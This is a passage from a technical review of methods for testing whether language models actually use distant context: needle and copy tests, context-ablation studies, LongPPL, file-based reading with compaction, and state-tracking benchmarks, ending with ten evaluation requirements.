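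In a copy test in the same paper, Godey and Artzi gave the models a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again, and measured how well they predicted the second half. With 1,024 tokens in each half, the ordinary full-attention model had a loss of 13.8, worse than the 10.8 it would have had by spreading probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. Yet this model had found nearly every needle in inputs about twice as long as the two halves together. With the copying head, it predicted the repeated half almost perfectly. The head therefore greatly improved copying in the full-attention model within its training length, where the needle scores were already too close to 100% to show any difference.

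### Sliding windows, linear attention and BABILong

The 14.3% suggests a baseline for any model with a limited window. If needles are equally likely to be anywhere in an input of L tokens, a model that sees only the last W tokens should find about W/L of them.

Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues, who had shown that Llama-3.1-8B keeps most of its benchmark average with a very short window, also tested it on needles. They compared it with LoLCATs, a method that converts a trained model to linear attention, which replaces the growing store of keys and values with a fixed-size state. The conversion uses 40 million tokens of further training and keeps a sliding window alongside the state. The windowed model needed no training. These are the results at 4,000 tokens with a window of 256:

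| Test | Window only | LoLCATs | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle: a number in repetitive text | 14.6% | 2.2% | 100% |
| Needle: a long identifier in essays | 19.6% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| BABILong, first five tasks | 15% | 3% | 60% |

The window covers about 6% of the input, so the windowed model found two to three times as many needles as were directly within its reach. Some information probably passed from layer to layer, as it did when DeLise and Cromelin hid a code outside the window. LoLCATs did worse than the baseline, even though it has a window of the same size as well as its state. The state seems to have interfered with retrieval through the window. This is strong evidence against using this low-compute conversion for finding needles, but not against linear attention in models trained with it from the start.

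BABILong hides short stories in the text of old books. The stories contain facts such as where Mary went, and to answer a question the model must use one to three of these facts or work out relations between people and places. This takes more reasoning than most needle tests, but the answers are easier to guess because many are "yes", "no" or one of a few rooms.

On all 20 BABILong tasks at 8,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.2% with full attention and 36.6% when each layer could attend to only 64 tokens. On most of the RULER tasks, the same restriction reduced its score from 99.2% to 4.0%. Because the model kept most of its BABILong score after losing nearly all direct access to the text, a score of 40% is weak evidence of memory unless the evaluator also reports the model's score without the distant text.

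The positive control can also fail. In the same experiment, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.1% with both full attention and the 64-token window, although it had scored 60% on the first five tasks at 4,000 tokens. QwQ-32B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, scored 15.5% with full attention, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size, scored 72.6%. The format of the answers may explain the low scores, but the paper doesn't investigate this. When full attention does no better than a 64-token window, the test can't show how much memory any other design has lost.

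## Removing distant context from real data

Researchers remove or scramble the distant part of real sequences and measure how much worse the model predicts what follows. This tests whether ordinary text contains anything useful that far back, and whether the model's predictions improve because of it. A needle test shows only whether the model can find a fact that an evaluator has planted.

### The gain from distant text

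The evaluator chooses a distance d and runs the model on each target token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the last d tokens. The gain is

$$\text{gain}(d) = \text{loss without the text beyond } d \;-\; \text{loss with it}$$

The gain is positive if the distant text improved the predictions and negative if it made them worse. Instead of deleting the distant text, the evaluator can replace it with text from another document or shuffle its words, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys the order.

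Suppose a model predicts 1,000 tokens near the end of a contract, and ten of them are names and amounts that appear only in the opening pages. The model gives each of these ten a probability of 60% when it has the opening pages and 1% when it doesn't. The extra text also makes its other predictions slightly worse, raising the average loss on the remaining 990 tokens by 0.04.

| Target tokens | Loss without opening pages | Loss with them | Gain |
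|---|---|---|---|
| 10 names and amounts | 4.6 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| 990 others | 2.50 | 2.54 | −0.04 |
| All 1,000 | 2.521 | 2.520 | 0.001 |

The opening pages make the names and amounts 60 times more likely, but the average gain is almost zero. Relay's loss stayed at 2.90 when its developers deleted most of a novel, which could hide the same effect. An average gain of zero is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use distant text.

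### Early results with LSTMs

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) applied the method to LSTM language models in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*. Deleting all but the last 150 tokens of context in news articles, or the last 250 in Wikipedia articles, raised perplexity by only 1%. They concluded that the models used about 200 tokens on average, but the number depended on the word being predicted. Only the last ten tokens mattered for words such as "the", while rare words benefited from more than 200.

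Shuffling the words that were more than 50 tokens back made no difference to the LSTMs' loss, but replacing them with random text did. The LSTMs therefore used the distant words but not their order, which suggests that they retained only rough information about the topic.

Khandelwal and colleagues altered the text only at test time. The models had never seen anything like it in training, so a rise in loss could come from the unfamiliar input as well as from the missing information. They acknowledge this and describe their measured losses as upper bounds. The problem doesn't affect their finding about word order, because the loss didn't rise in that test.

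### Training on the altered text

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, dealt with unfamiliar input by training a new transformer for each kind of alteration. They then calculated how much of the benefit of distant text each alteration removed:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{\text{loss with altered text} - \text{loss with full text}}{\text{loss with no distant text} - \text{loss with full text}}$$

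If the loss is 2.96 with full text, 2.97 with altered text and 3.00 with no distant text, the alteration has removed a quarter of the benefit of the distant text.

They altered blocks of 512 tokens from Wikipedia and measured the effect on the next 256 tokens (mid-range) and on the 256 after those (long-range):

| Alteration | Mid-range | Long-range |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
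| Shuffle words within groups of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the order of sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Substitute the preceding 512 tokens of the document | 55% | 69% |

Unlike the LSTMs, these transformers benefited from the order of distant words. The last row shows that topic alone explains less than half of the benefit, since earlier text from the same document would usually be on the same topic. According to the paper's abstract, shuffling words within sentences removes less than 15% of the usable information, but in the long-range test, a full shuffle within each sentence removed 55%.

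These percentages are shares of a small benefit. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by about 4%, which is a reduction of only 0.04 in the loss.

Retraining completely changed some conclusions. When O'Connor and Andreas deleted everything except nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs at test time only, predictions got much worse. When they trained a model on text altered this way, its long-range predictions were slightly better than with the full text, probably because it overfitted less. Altering the input at test time shows what a finished model depends on, but finding out what information a design can learn to use requires retraining. Retraining is impractical for a large commercial model, so a rise in its loss after shuffling is weak evidence that it was using word order.

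### A pasted duplicate

*Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested the Routing Transformer, which accepts 8,192 tokens. On books published before 1919, the model's perplexity stopped falling once it had about 2,000 tokens of context. Shuffling or replacing up to 6,000 tokens of more distant context had no notable effect on average perplexity.

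They also tested a version of the model with only local attention. The Routing Transformer outperformed it by about the same amount at every context length, so most of its advantage came from better use of nearby text. Someone who compared the two models only at 8,000 tokens could easily have mistaken this advantage for long-range ability.

The flat curve could mean that the books contained little useful information so far back, or that the model couldn't use it. To distinguish these explanations, Sun and colleagues pasted a copy of the passage the model was about to predict into the earlier text. A copy within the last 512 tokens made the passage very easy to predict, but a copy more than about 2,000 tokens back didn't help. Since the input contained the answer, a lack of information can't explain this failure.

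The model could still use single words from further back. About 10% of the tested tokens had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, and predictions of these kept improving as the context grew to 8,000 tokens. In one novel, the model had to predict the number in the heading "Chapter V". Changing "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V" in the previous heading, 2,300 tokens back, raised the loss on that number by more than 10, so its probability fell by a factor of over 22,000. Longer context also helped more with novels than with magazines and textbooks. But when the model had to pick the true continuation of a passage from six candidates, context beyond 2,000 tokens didn't help.

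### Newer models

Newer models no longer plateau at 2,000 tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that the perplexity of three long-context models kept falling as the context grew from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. In almost all settings, each doubling made more than 40% of tokens easier to predict. That figure counts even tiny improvements, and random changes would also make many tokens easier to predict, so the better evidence is that more tokens became easier than harder.

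*Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that in many kinds of text the loss kept falling as the context grew to at least 10,000 characters. This is only about 2,300 tokens, not far beyond the old plateau. The paper also found that models learn long-range structure only gradually during training, so a test early in training could underestimate a design.

Noise can easily hide gains this small. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) uses similar curves for four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and reports noise of about 0.02 bits per character at long context lengths. At 4.3 characters per token, that is a difference in loss of about 0.06 nats per token, which is larger than the 0.04 gain that O'Connor and Andreas studied. Comparing the same target tokens with and without distant text should remove much of this noise, because a difficult passage is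 difficult in both runs.

Most predictions need little context. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the shortest stretch of recent text from which a model could confidently predict the correct next token. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. With up to 7,000 tokens available, the last 96 were enough in 75–80% of cases. But they included only tokens that the models predicted correctly and confidently, so the figure excludes the hardest ones.

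Vakilian and colleagues also measured how much text a model needed to approximate its full-context probabilities. This usually took more text than predicting the correct token did. Distant text can therefore influence a model's predictions even when recent text is enough to get the next token right.

Removing context can lower question-answering scores as well as raise the loss. *LooGLE v2* (2025) tests models on questions about long real-world documents. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 24.2 with up to 128,000 tokens of each document, but 16.0 when the evaluators kept only a total of 16,000 tokens from the beginning and end. The text from the middle therefore helped, although even the higher score is low.

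### Choosing what to delete

The effect of deletion depends on what the evaluator deletes as well as how much. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) shows this on BABILong, where the evaluator knows which sentences contain the answer. Anthropic's Opus model scored 95–100% on the simplest task with inputs of 32,000 tokens. Cutting the input to a quarter of its length without regard to content lowered the score to 30%, because the cut removed facts needed for the answer. An equally large cut that removed only irrelevant text left the score at 95%.

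In real documents, the evaluator seldom knows where the useful text is. A reasonable control is to delete the same number of tokens from several other places and compare the results.

Deletion also moves the remaining tokens to earlier positions in the input. Vakilian and colleagues avoided this by keeping the full input and masking the distant part from attention. Such a mask has to apply to every token, not just the last one. Otherwise, distant information can still reach the last token through the tokens in between, as it did when DeLise and Cromelin placed a code outside the window.

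### Perplexity on the tokens that need distant text

Developers have often cited low perplexity as evidence that a model can handle very long inputs. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* argues that it may show only how well the model uses local information. In the contract example, the perplexity over all 1,000 tokens is 12.4 with or without the opening pages. On the ten names and amounts, it is about 1.7 with those pages and 100 without them.

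Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, proposed a measure called LongPPL that counts only tokens of this kind. A reference model first reads real documents and computes two probabilities for each token, one from the full preceding text and one from only the last 4,096 tokens. A token counts as a key token if

$$\log p_{\text{full}} - \log p_{\text{short}} > 2 \quad \text{and} \quad \log p_{\text{full}} > -2$$

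The first condition requires the distant text to make the token at least 7.4 times more likely. The second requires the token to have a probability of at least 13.5% with the full text, which excludes tokens that are hard to predict even then. LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens alone.

Fang and colleagues computed it on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens and compared it with several models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. Lower perplexity is better, so a useful measure should have a correlation close to −1:

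| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

This is strong evidence that LongPPL ranks models better than ordinary perplexity does. But a model may rank high without using the distant text, by predicting the key tokens from general knowledge. An easy check is to compute the same score with only the last 4,096 tokens as context and report both scores.

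The choice of reference model matters too. Llama-3.1-8B worked about as well as the much larger model in the main test, but the measure failed to distinguish models when each one chose its own key tokens, probably because each was then scored only on tokens it already predicted well. Lowering the first threshold from 2 to 1 weakened the correlation with RULER to −0.69. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips documents with fewer than ten key tokens because their scores are sometimes extremely large.

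A training experiment gives further evidence that these tokens matter. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on books, giving more weight to tokens that benefited from distant text. After 200 steps, the model scored 46% on LongEval, a retrieval test, compared with 24% after ordinary fine-tuning. On RULER, the scores were 49.7 and 42.7 respectively. When they trained on scientific papers instead, the LongEval gain was only two points, so its size depends heavily on the data. In *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) likewise suspect that weighting all tokens equally in training contributes to models' trouble with long inputs.

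### How much distant information text contains

A small gain may also mean that the distant context held little useful information. To measure how strongly distant parts of a text are related, researchers use mutual information, which is how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about another. Many have found that mutual information between single tokens falls slowly as the distance between them grows.

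*L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can be misleading, using the example of a text that repeats one randomly chosen token. Any two positions share all their information, however far apart they are. But the latest token is enough to predict the next one, so deleting everything else would not make the prediction worse.

Ordinary text repeats itself too. Sun and colleagues found that deleting distant occurrences of a word made no difference if the word also appeared in the last 2,000 tokens. If a lease gives the tenant's name on every page, deleting the first page will have little effect even on a model that could have used it. Evaluators therefore can't conclude from a gain of zero that a model is unable to use distant text, unless they check that the information isn't also available nearby.

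Chen and colleagues instead measured the mutual information between the two parts of a block of L tokens. One of their two estimates is the gain from deleting the first part, added up over every token in the second:

$$I(L) \approx \sum_{\text{tokens in second part}} \left(\text{loss without first part} - \text{loss with first part}\right)$$

The other estimate replaces the first part of the block with an unrelated one instead of deleting it. The losses came from running Llama 3.1 405B on old books and Wikipedia. Both estimates grew roughly as a power of the length, L^β. For blocks divided into unequal parts, β was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8.

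If β is 0.7, a block ten times longer contains only five times as much shared information, so the gain per token is halved. The total amount of long-range dependency can therefore keep growing while its effect on the average loss gets harder to detect.

These estimates include short-range dependencies, since the first words after the division depend heavily on the words just before it. They are also limited by what the language model can use, and Chen and colleagues think they are probably too low for long blocks. It is also uncertain whether the power law continues indefinitely. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates for text converge extremely slowly, so the observed growth may partly reflect the limited lengths measured.

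### What this implies for memory size

Chen and colleagues prove that a model can capture all of this shared information only if its memory grows at least as fast as the information does. Like the counting bound for copying, the proof rests on how much a state can store. Full attention's store of keys and values grows in proportion to the sequence length, which is more than fast enough, but a fixed-size state must eventually become too small.

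A fixed-size state may run out of room only at very long context lengths. The steepest of their fits for unequal parts is 1.65 × L^0.83 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), which gives about 230,000 bits for a million tokens if the fit still holds at that length. The Mamba model that Jelassi and colleagues trained to copy strings has room for 12.6 million bits in its state, about 55 times as much.

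However, the theorem gives only a minimum, and a model may need to store far more than the shared information. When the phone-book test gives the name last, for example, the answer is a single number, but the state has to hold every number in the book.

Chen and colleagues also trained transformers and Mamba models on books, using sequences of 4,096 tokens. A 125-million-parameter transformer and a 130-million-parameter Mamba predicted early tokens about equally well, but the transformer predicted later ones better. They consider this consistent with their theory. But the steepest fit gives a minimum of only about 2,400 bits at this length, so Mamba's difficulty is probably learning what to store or having to store many things that never come up again.

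### Distant enhancers in DNA

The same question arises for models that predict a gene's activity from DNA. Cells start reading a gene near a stretch of DNA called its promoter. Other stretches, called enhancers, can increase the gene's activity from tens of thousands of bases away. The review *In silico prediction of variant effects* reports that Enformer, a model designed to use such distant DNA, has a reach of about 100,000 bases.

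*Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions*, which introduced Enformer, presented evidence that the model uses distant enhancers. For several genes with experimentally confirmed enhancers, its developers scored how much each part of the input affected the prediction. The scores highlighted enhancers more than 20,000 bases away. Scores for an earlier model, Basenji2, were zero at that distance because its reach was too short.

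These scores show that distant DNA influences Enformer's predictions, but not that the influence is as large as it should be. *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters* (Karollus, Mauermeier and Gagneur, 2023) tested this by comparing predictions from Enformer and similar models with measured data. The data came from two large observational studies and five sets of perturbation experiments, in which biologists alter DNA or its activity and measure the effect on genes. The models captured the effects of promoters but mostly ignored distant enhancers.

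This test has an important advantage over deleting text from a book, because a perturbation experiment measures how much a gene's activity changes. A model that predicts almost no change where the experiment found a large one has clearly missed a real effect. A language model's loss can't be checked this way, since nobody knows how much even a perfect model's loss should rise when the first chapter is missing.

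Newer work suggests that distant effects may be relatively uncommon. *Modeling nascent transcription from chromatin landscape and structure with CLASTER* describes a newer prediction model, and its results support a mostly local picture of gene regulation. The paper also cites experiments in which changes outside genes mainly affected the nearest gene. *Single-cell analysis of chromatin and expression reveals age- and sex-associated alterations* cites earlier work on developing muscle cells, in which adding DNA from outside the promoter greatly improved predictions. That result is compatible with mostly local regulation, because DNA can lie outside the promoter and still be fairly close to the gene.

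If most regulation is local, a model can predict gene activity well on average while making almost no use of distant enhancers, but it would be wrong about the genes those enhancers control.

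## Tests on real documents and long tasks

Tests on real documents use questions that someone might plausibly have about a report, a contract, a novel or a body of code. The evidence is part of the original text, unlike a planted needle, and the model may have to combine several pieces of it. These tests are closer to ordinary use than those discussed so far, but evaluators lose most of their control over distance, load and distractors, which makes scores harder to interpret.

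### LongBench v2, AA-LCR and HELM Long Context

LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions about inputs of 8,000 to about 2 million words, including sets of documents, long dialogues, code and tables. In one question, the model must translate a sentence from Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia, using a grammar of about a million characters. AA-LCR, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has 100 questions about sets of documents that average about 100,000 tokens. In one of them, the model must rank industries by consumer-related infringements over three decades, leaving out broadcasting.

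Belcak and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol with the benchmarks' standard input. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 68.0% on LongBench v2 and 65.0% on AA-LCR, while GPT 5.6 Sol scored 70.8% and 82.0%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

*HELM Long Context*, by Mai and Attia, describes Stanford's September 2025 leaderboard, which compares ten models on five tasks from existing benchmarks. Two tasks mix the passages needed for an answer with distractor passages, two concern the plots of novels, and the fifth is MRCR. Each task has 100 questions, as AA-LCR does, so a score of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

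The leaderboard's limit of 128,000 tokens is actually a limit of 128,000 words, because Mai and Attia counted tokens by splitting the text at spaces. At 1.33 tokens per word, the longest inputs come to about 170,000 tokens. The limit is the same for every task, so the scores don't show how performance changes with length, and a model with a low score might have done just as badly on a short input.

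### What a right answer can rest on

A model can answer a question about a long document without using most of it, or any of it. Suppose the document is a lease, the question is who must repair the roof, and the options are the landlord, the tenant, the tenant's bank and the local council. A model could use general knowledge to rule out the bank and the council and to favour one of the other two. If it does use the lease, it may need only one clause.

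Running the same questions with less and less of the input shows how much each part contributes. Here are invented scores for a test with four options per question, where the chance level is 25%:

| What the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| Options only | 34% |
| Question and options | 45% |
| Question, options and the most relevant page | 66% |
| Question, options and the whole document | 70% |

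The document adds 25 points, but one page supplies 21 of them, so at most four points are evidence that the rest of the document helped. Readers couldn't see this if a paper reported only the 70% score.

In published results on LooGLE v2, cutting out the middle of the documents lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score, so the omitted text helped. But without the model's score when given only the questions, it isn't clear how much of the remaining score came from the documents.

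*100-LongBench* also criticises most benchmarks for not separating a model's long-context performance from its general ability. If one model falls from 90% on short inputs to 72% on long ones, and another falls from 60% to 57%, the first is more useful on long inputs, but its score drops by 18 points, compared with 3 for the second.

Evaluators can also build the control into the questions. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) gave ten models novels together with pairs of claims about them, one true and one false, and counted a pair only if the model judged both correctly. A model that calls every plausible claim true therefore scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores about 25%. GPT-4o scored highest, at 55.8%, on a task that human readers found easy. The models did much better on pairs that a single sentence could settle than on pairs that required reasoning about the whole book.

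Testing models on invented facts keeps them from relying on general knowledge. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) filled a database with made-up facts and generated documents from it, so the right answers were known in advance. Some questions asked about people, things or details that were missing from the documents, so any specific answer was a fabrication. At 32,000 tokens, the best of 35 models fabricated answers to 1.19% of these questions. At 200,000 tokens, every model exceeded 10%.

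That comparison overstates the effect of length, because only 11 of the 35 models were given the longest test. GLM 4.5, which had a fabrication rate below 2% at 32,000 tokens, was not among them. Comparing a single model's results across lengths is safer. GLM 4.5's overall accuracy fell from about 97% at 32,000 tokens to about 87% at 128,000, and general knowledge can't have raised either figure.

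### Reading from files

In *You don't need long context*, Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA tested whether models need the whole input in context. They stored each document as a file and gave the model the question, the file names and a set of commands. A search command returns the lines that contain a given word, and a reading command returns at most 8,000 characters. For the Kalamang question, the model searched 19,000 lines of grammar for a word from the sentence and then read 36 lines around a match.

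The conversation also had a length limit. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, for example, the model had to summarise its progress once the conversation reached 12,000. A new conversation then began with only the task and the summary. Belcak and colleagues call this compaction. They also estimate that, for three open models, generating a token costs 3.6 to 7 times as much with a context of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000.

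| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, standard input | Opus 4.5, files | GPT 5.6 Sol, standard input | GPT 5.6 Sol, files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| AA-LCR | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| LOONG | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| Needle in a Haystack | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| RULER | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| Counting-Stars | 98.5 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| BABILong | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

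The limit was 48,000 tokens for Needle in a Haystack and 16,000 for the rest. In Counting-Stars, the model must recover 32 numbers from a long text.

One of the clearest comparisons comes from AA-LCR, where the standard input is roughly 100,000 tokens per question, based on the paper's token totals. With files, GPT 5.6 Sol took in about 11,000 new tokens per question, including instructions, so it can have read only about a tenth of the text. LOONG's questions are harder to answer from part of the text because the evidence is supposed to be spread across several complete reports, legal cases or papers. But with a 48,000-token limit, GPT 5.6 Sol scored 84.6 after taking in about 15,000 tokens per question, compared with 79.3 when it received all 170,000.

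The largest gains are harder to interpret. The RULER inputs were 256,000 and 500,000 tokens long, but Opus 4.5's context window is 200,000 tokens, and the paper doesn't explain how the baseline handled the excess. If the baseline truncated the inputs to fit, Opus 4.5 received about 59% of the text on average, which is close to its score of 62.5. But GPT 5.6 Sol, whose window was large enough, scored only 65.5, so truncation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The needle test, where Opus 4.5 gained 40 points, also had inputs of up to about 500,000 tokens.

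The models in the LongBench v2 baseline probably didn't read the full input. Opus 4.5 took in only about 35,000 new tokens per question and GPT 5.6 Sol about 18,000, though some inputs are millions of tokens long. Both reused many stored tokens from earlier turns, which happened in none of the other six baselines. This suggests that the baseline models were also reading from files, but without the 16,000-token limit. If so, the changes of −0.4 and +1.8 points measure the effect of the limit, not the difference between selective reading and reading everything.

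The models also wrote much more when they had files. On AA-LCR, Opus 4.5 produced fewer than 500 tokens per question in the baseline and about 3,000 with files. Reciting the evidence before answering improves scores on needle tests, so some of the gain may come from the extra writing. The study is good evidence that these models didn't need the whole text in context, but weaker evidence that having it there hurt their performance. A baseline with the full text and the same amount of writing would separate the effect of the extra writing from the effect of keeping the full text out of context.

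A model can answer correctly about a 100,000-token document without carrying information across 100,000 tokens, because the search command goes through the whole file and brings a passage to within a few thousand tokens of where the model must use it. This is a serious problem for comparing architectures, but not for someone who only wants to know the tenant's name. The model's own reach does matter to that person if the system has no search tool, or if the right search words are hard to guess, as in the needle test about the vegan and the Brandade.

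### Long tasks and written summaries

An agent that repairs software or looks up information creates its own long input, because each command and its result are added to the conversation. On six benchmarks of such tasks, compaction changed Opus 4.5's score by −3.7 to +5.6 points and GPT 5.6 Sol's by −3.3 to +4.4 points, depending on the limit.

Most of these tasks were not very long, however. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, GPT 5.6 Sol's median history without compaction was 18,000 tokens, and the longest was 173,000. With a limit of 48,000 tokens, the typical run therefore never triggered compaction. A large loss on the few long tasks could barely change the average over all of them.

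Belcak and colleagues also ran a much more demanding version, in which the model started a new conversation after every action. Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified went from 70.0% to 70.2%, and GPT 5.6 Sol's went from 84.4% to 82.4%. Every run now depended on the written summary, and no context exceeded 16,000 tokens, so these results are stronger evidence that a short summary can hold the information such tasks require.

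The result doesn't hold for all models or tasks. Qwen 3 Coder Next's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 53.0% to 3.6% with a 16,000-token limit, mostly because the model wrote so much that it made little progress between summaries. On FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, both main models lost at least 1.3 points at every limit.

Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that compaction loses information. They give the example of an agent that observes a long series of coin tosses and must later report one of them. A summary of limited size must eventually omit some tosses, just as a fixed-size state must. They propose keeping the full record in a file the agent can search. They also say that their evidence doesn't rule out tasks that benefit from a long context.

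### StateBench

Selective reading works well when a few passages determine the answer, but in some documents nearly every line can change it. *StateBench* (2026), a benchmark from the non-profit research institute Ai2, tests how well models keep track of facts that change. Ai2 illustrates this with a mystery novel in which John gives Mary the knife just before a murder.

The test items themselves are synthetic. Several variables receive starting values, a long series of updates follows, and the model must give or choose the final values. The accompanying paper, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), distinguishes four kinds of update:

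| Kind of update | Example | What determines the final value of x |
|---|---|---|
| Set once | x is 4 | The one line that sets x |
| Overwritten | x is 4, later x is 2 | The last line that sets x |
| Changed relative to itself | x becomes x + 5 | Every change since x was last set |
| Swapped | x and y trade values | Every swap that the value went through |

The developers generate a problem with swaps, then derive the other three versions by replacing each swap with a simpler update. All four have the same number of variables and the same positions for the updates, so if a model does worse on swaps, distance is not the reason. Documents contain 8 to 64,000 updates, in six formats including program code, spreadsheet cells and people moving between rooms.

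In one experiment, the developers trained 275-million-parameter models on documents with 8 to 256 updates. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent design with a fixed-size state, was perfect on the first three kinds even at 64,000 updates, while the better of two transformers began to fail at about ten times the training length. The transformers didn't fully learn swaps even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet did, and one version of it kept working at up to about ten times those lengths.

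This reverses the usual ranking on copy tasks, where transformers did better than models with a fixed-size state. Much of the difference comes from how much information the model has to store. Five items can be in only 120 different orders, so the current order takes less than 7 bits to store, however many swaps there have been. The hard part is applying every swap correctly and in sequence.

Pretrained models did worse. Two 7-billion-parameter models, scored on whichever of the six formats suited them best, handled values set once, got about 90% right when later lines overwrote them, and were at chance on swaps at every length. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two GPT-6 models did well on the first two kinds. On the other two, they fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, far below their context window sizes. *LEAPS* (2026), which tested thirty models at 8,000 to 512,000 tokens,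 also found state tracking much harder for them than recall.

### Could selective reading solve it?

A file search would easily solve the first two kinds of problem, since one line holds the answer. When each update changes a variable relative to its current value, a search can collect the relevant lines, but there may be thousands to add up. Swaps are worse because, with four variables, a random swap has an even chance of involving the one that currently holds the value. Tracing the value back therefore means visiting about half of all the swaps since it was set.

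Reading the whole document in pieces is more promising, because the model only has to carry the current values from one piece to the next. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) tested a version of this on documents in which five people swap rooms up to 1,000 times. The model read 50 lines at a time and listed the swaps, and an ordinary program applied them in order. Seven models solved every document this way. When ten models read the whole document and reasoned about it without the program, three solved all five 1,000-swap documents and four solved none.

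As a control, Lee's test included the answer that nobody has moved, which requires no reading. At 1,000 swaps, this answer places 1.4 of the five people correctly on average. Three of the models that reasoned alone did worse.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of the three models that succeeded, used about 28 reasoning tokens per swap. At that rate, the longest StateBench documents would take about 1.8 million reasoning tokens, so a model would have to split the work into pieces anyway.

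The perfect scores are limited evidence. With five documents per length, a method that succeeds only 55% of the time still has a 5% chance of getting all five right. The program did the bookkeeping, so the result doesn't show that a model's own summaries would be accurate enough. Because every line had the same format, a simple text-matching rule and a program to apply the swaps also solved every document, without a language model.

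Errors also persist in this kind of task. In a separate experiment, one misread event near the start made the recorded state wrong at all 43,410 later positions. Ordinary text is much harder to read than fixed-format lines. On 500 free-form comments from software issue trackers, a model Lee had adapted for the task got 68.8% of the recorded values right. A baseline that went by how often each value occurred in the training projects got 61.0%.

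It is uncertain how often real tasks resemble the swaps, but *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* offers a way to measure this. The developers counted the steps in a program at which changing a variable's value could alter the final output. They did this for short Python programs from an existing test of code understanding, and the results clustered at both extremes. In some programs hardly any steps mattered, so a reader could search for those few. In others nearly all of them did, so a reader had to follow the program from beginning to end.

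## What to require before accepting a long-context claim

A developer who says a model handles a million tokens may mean only that it accepts them. When Mai and Attia set up their leaderboard, they listed the long-context results that developers had already published. Amazon had published none for Nova Premier, which has a million-token window. More recently, Mirendil (2026) announced that its model Fern "holds up to 10M tokens of context", but the announcement, which was about a funding round, reports no tests at that length.

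*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, meaning how well a score supports the claim people draw from it. The paper recommends first defining precisely what the test measures. For long context, this means stating which of the four claims is being made, and at what distance, load and total length.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | Result that would refute it |
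|---|---|---|
| The model accepts a long input | One run at the stated length, with a check that the system dropped nothing | An error or silent truncation |
| It could carry the information | A proof, or a hand-built set of weights, that holds at realistic precision | A reach or memory too small for the distance or load |
| It learns to carry the information | A score clearly above the memoryless baseline, which falls to that baseline without the source | A score at the baseline on a test that a positive control passes |
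| It uses distant information on real data and performs better | A higher score with the distant text than without it, on the same questions | A gain too small to matter, even at the top of its confidence interval, on questions that need the distant text |

A score at the baseline refutes the claim for the model tested, but not for its design.

### Ten requirements

These apply to any test of whether a model learns to carry distant information or benefits from it.

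1. Mark the chance level and the memoryless baseline on every plot. A line at 5% would have shown at once that both models in the *Pointer* model card seemed to be guessing.
2. Run a positive control and check that it passes, because a bug or an awkward answer format can make any model fail.
3. Remove the source and run the same items again, because whatever the model still scores came from somewhere else.
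4. Vary distance separately from total length and load, because a model may cope with one and fail at another.
5. Draw a new delay and position for each example, because a network can solve a fixed-delay task by timing alone.
6. Use informative filler and include distractors, because a model can learn to skip blanks without being able to ignore text that resembles the answer.
7. Give every model the same amount of tuning, because some recurrent models succeed only in a narrow range of learning rates.
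8. State the training lengths and any pretraining, because readers can't otherwise tell length extrapolation from practice, or a better design from better starting weights.
9. Report a short-window baseline, in which the model gets only the most recent tokens, because these may be enough for most of the score.
10. Include at least one test on real data, because success with planted facts doesn't show that a model benefits from distant text in ordinary documents.

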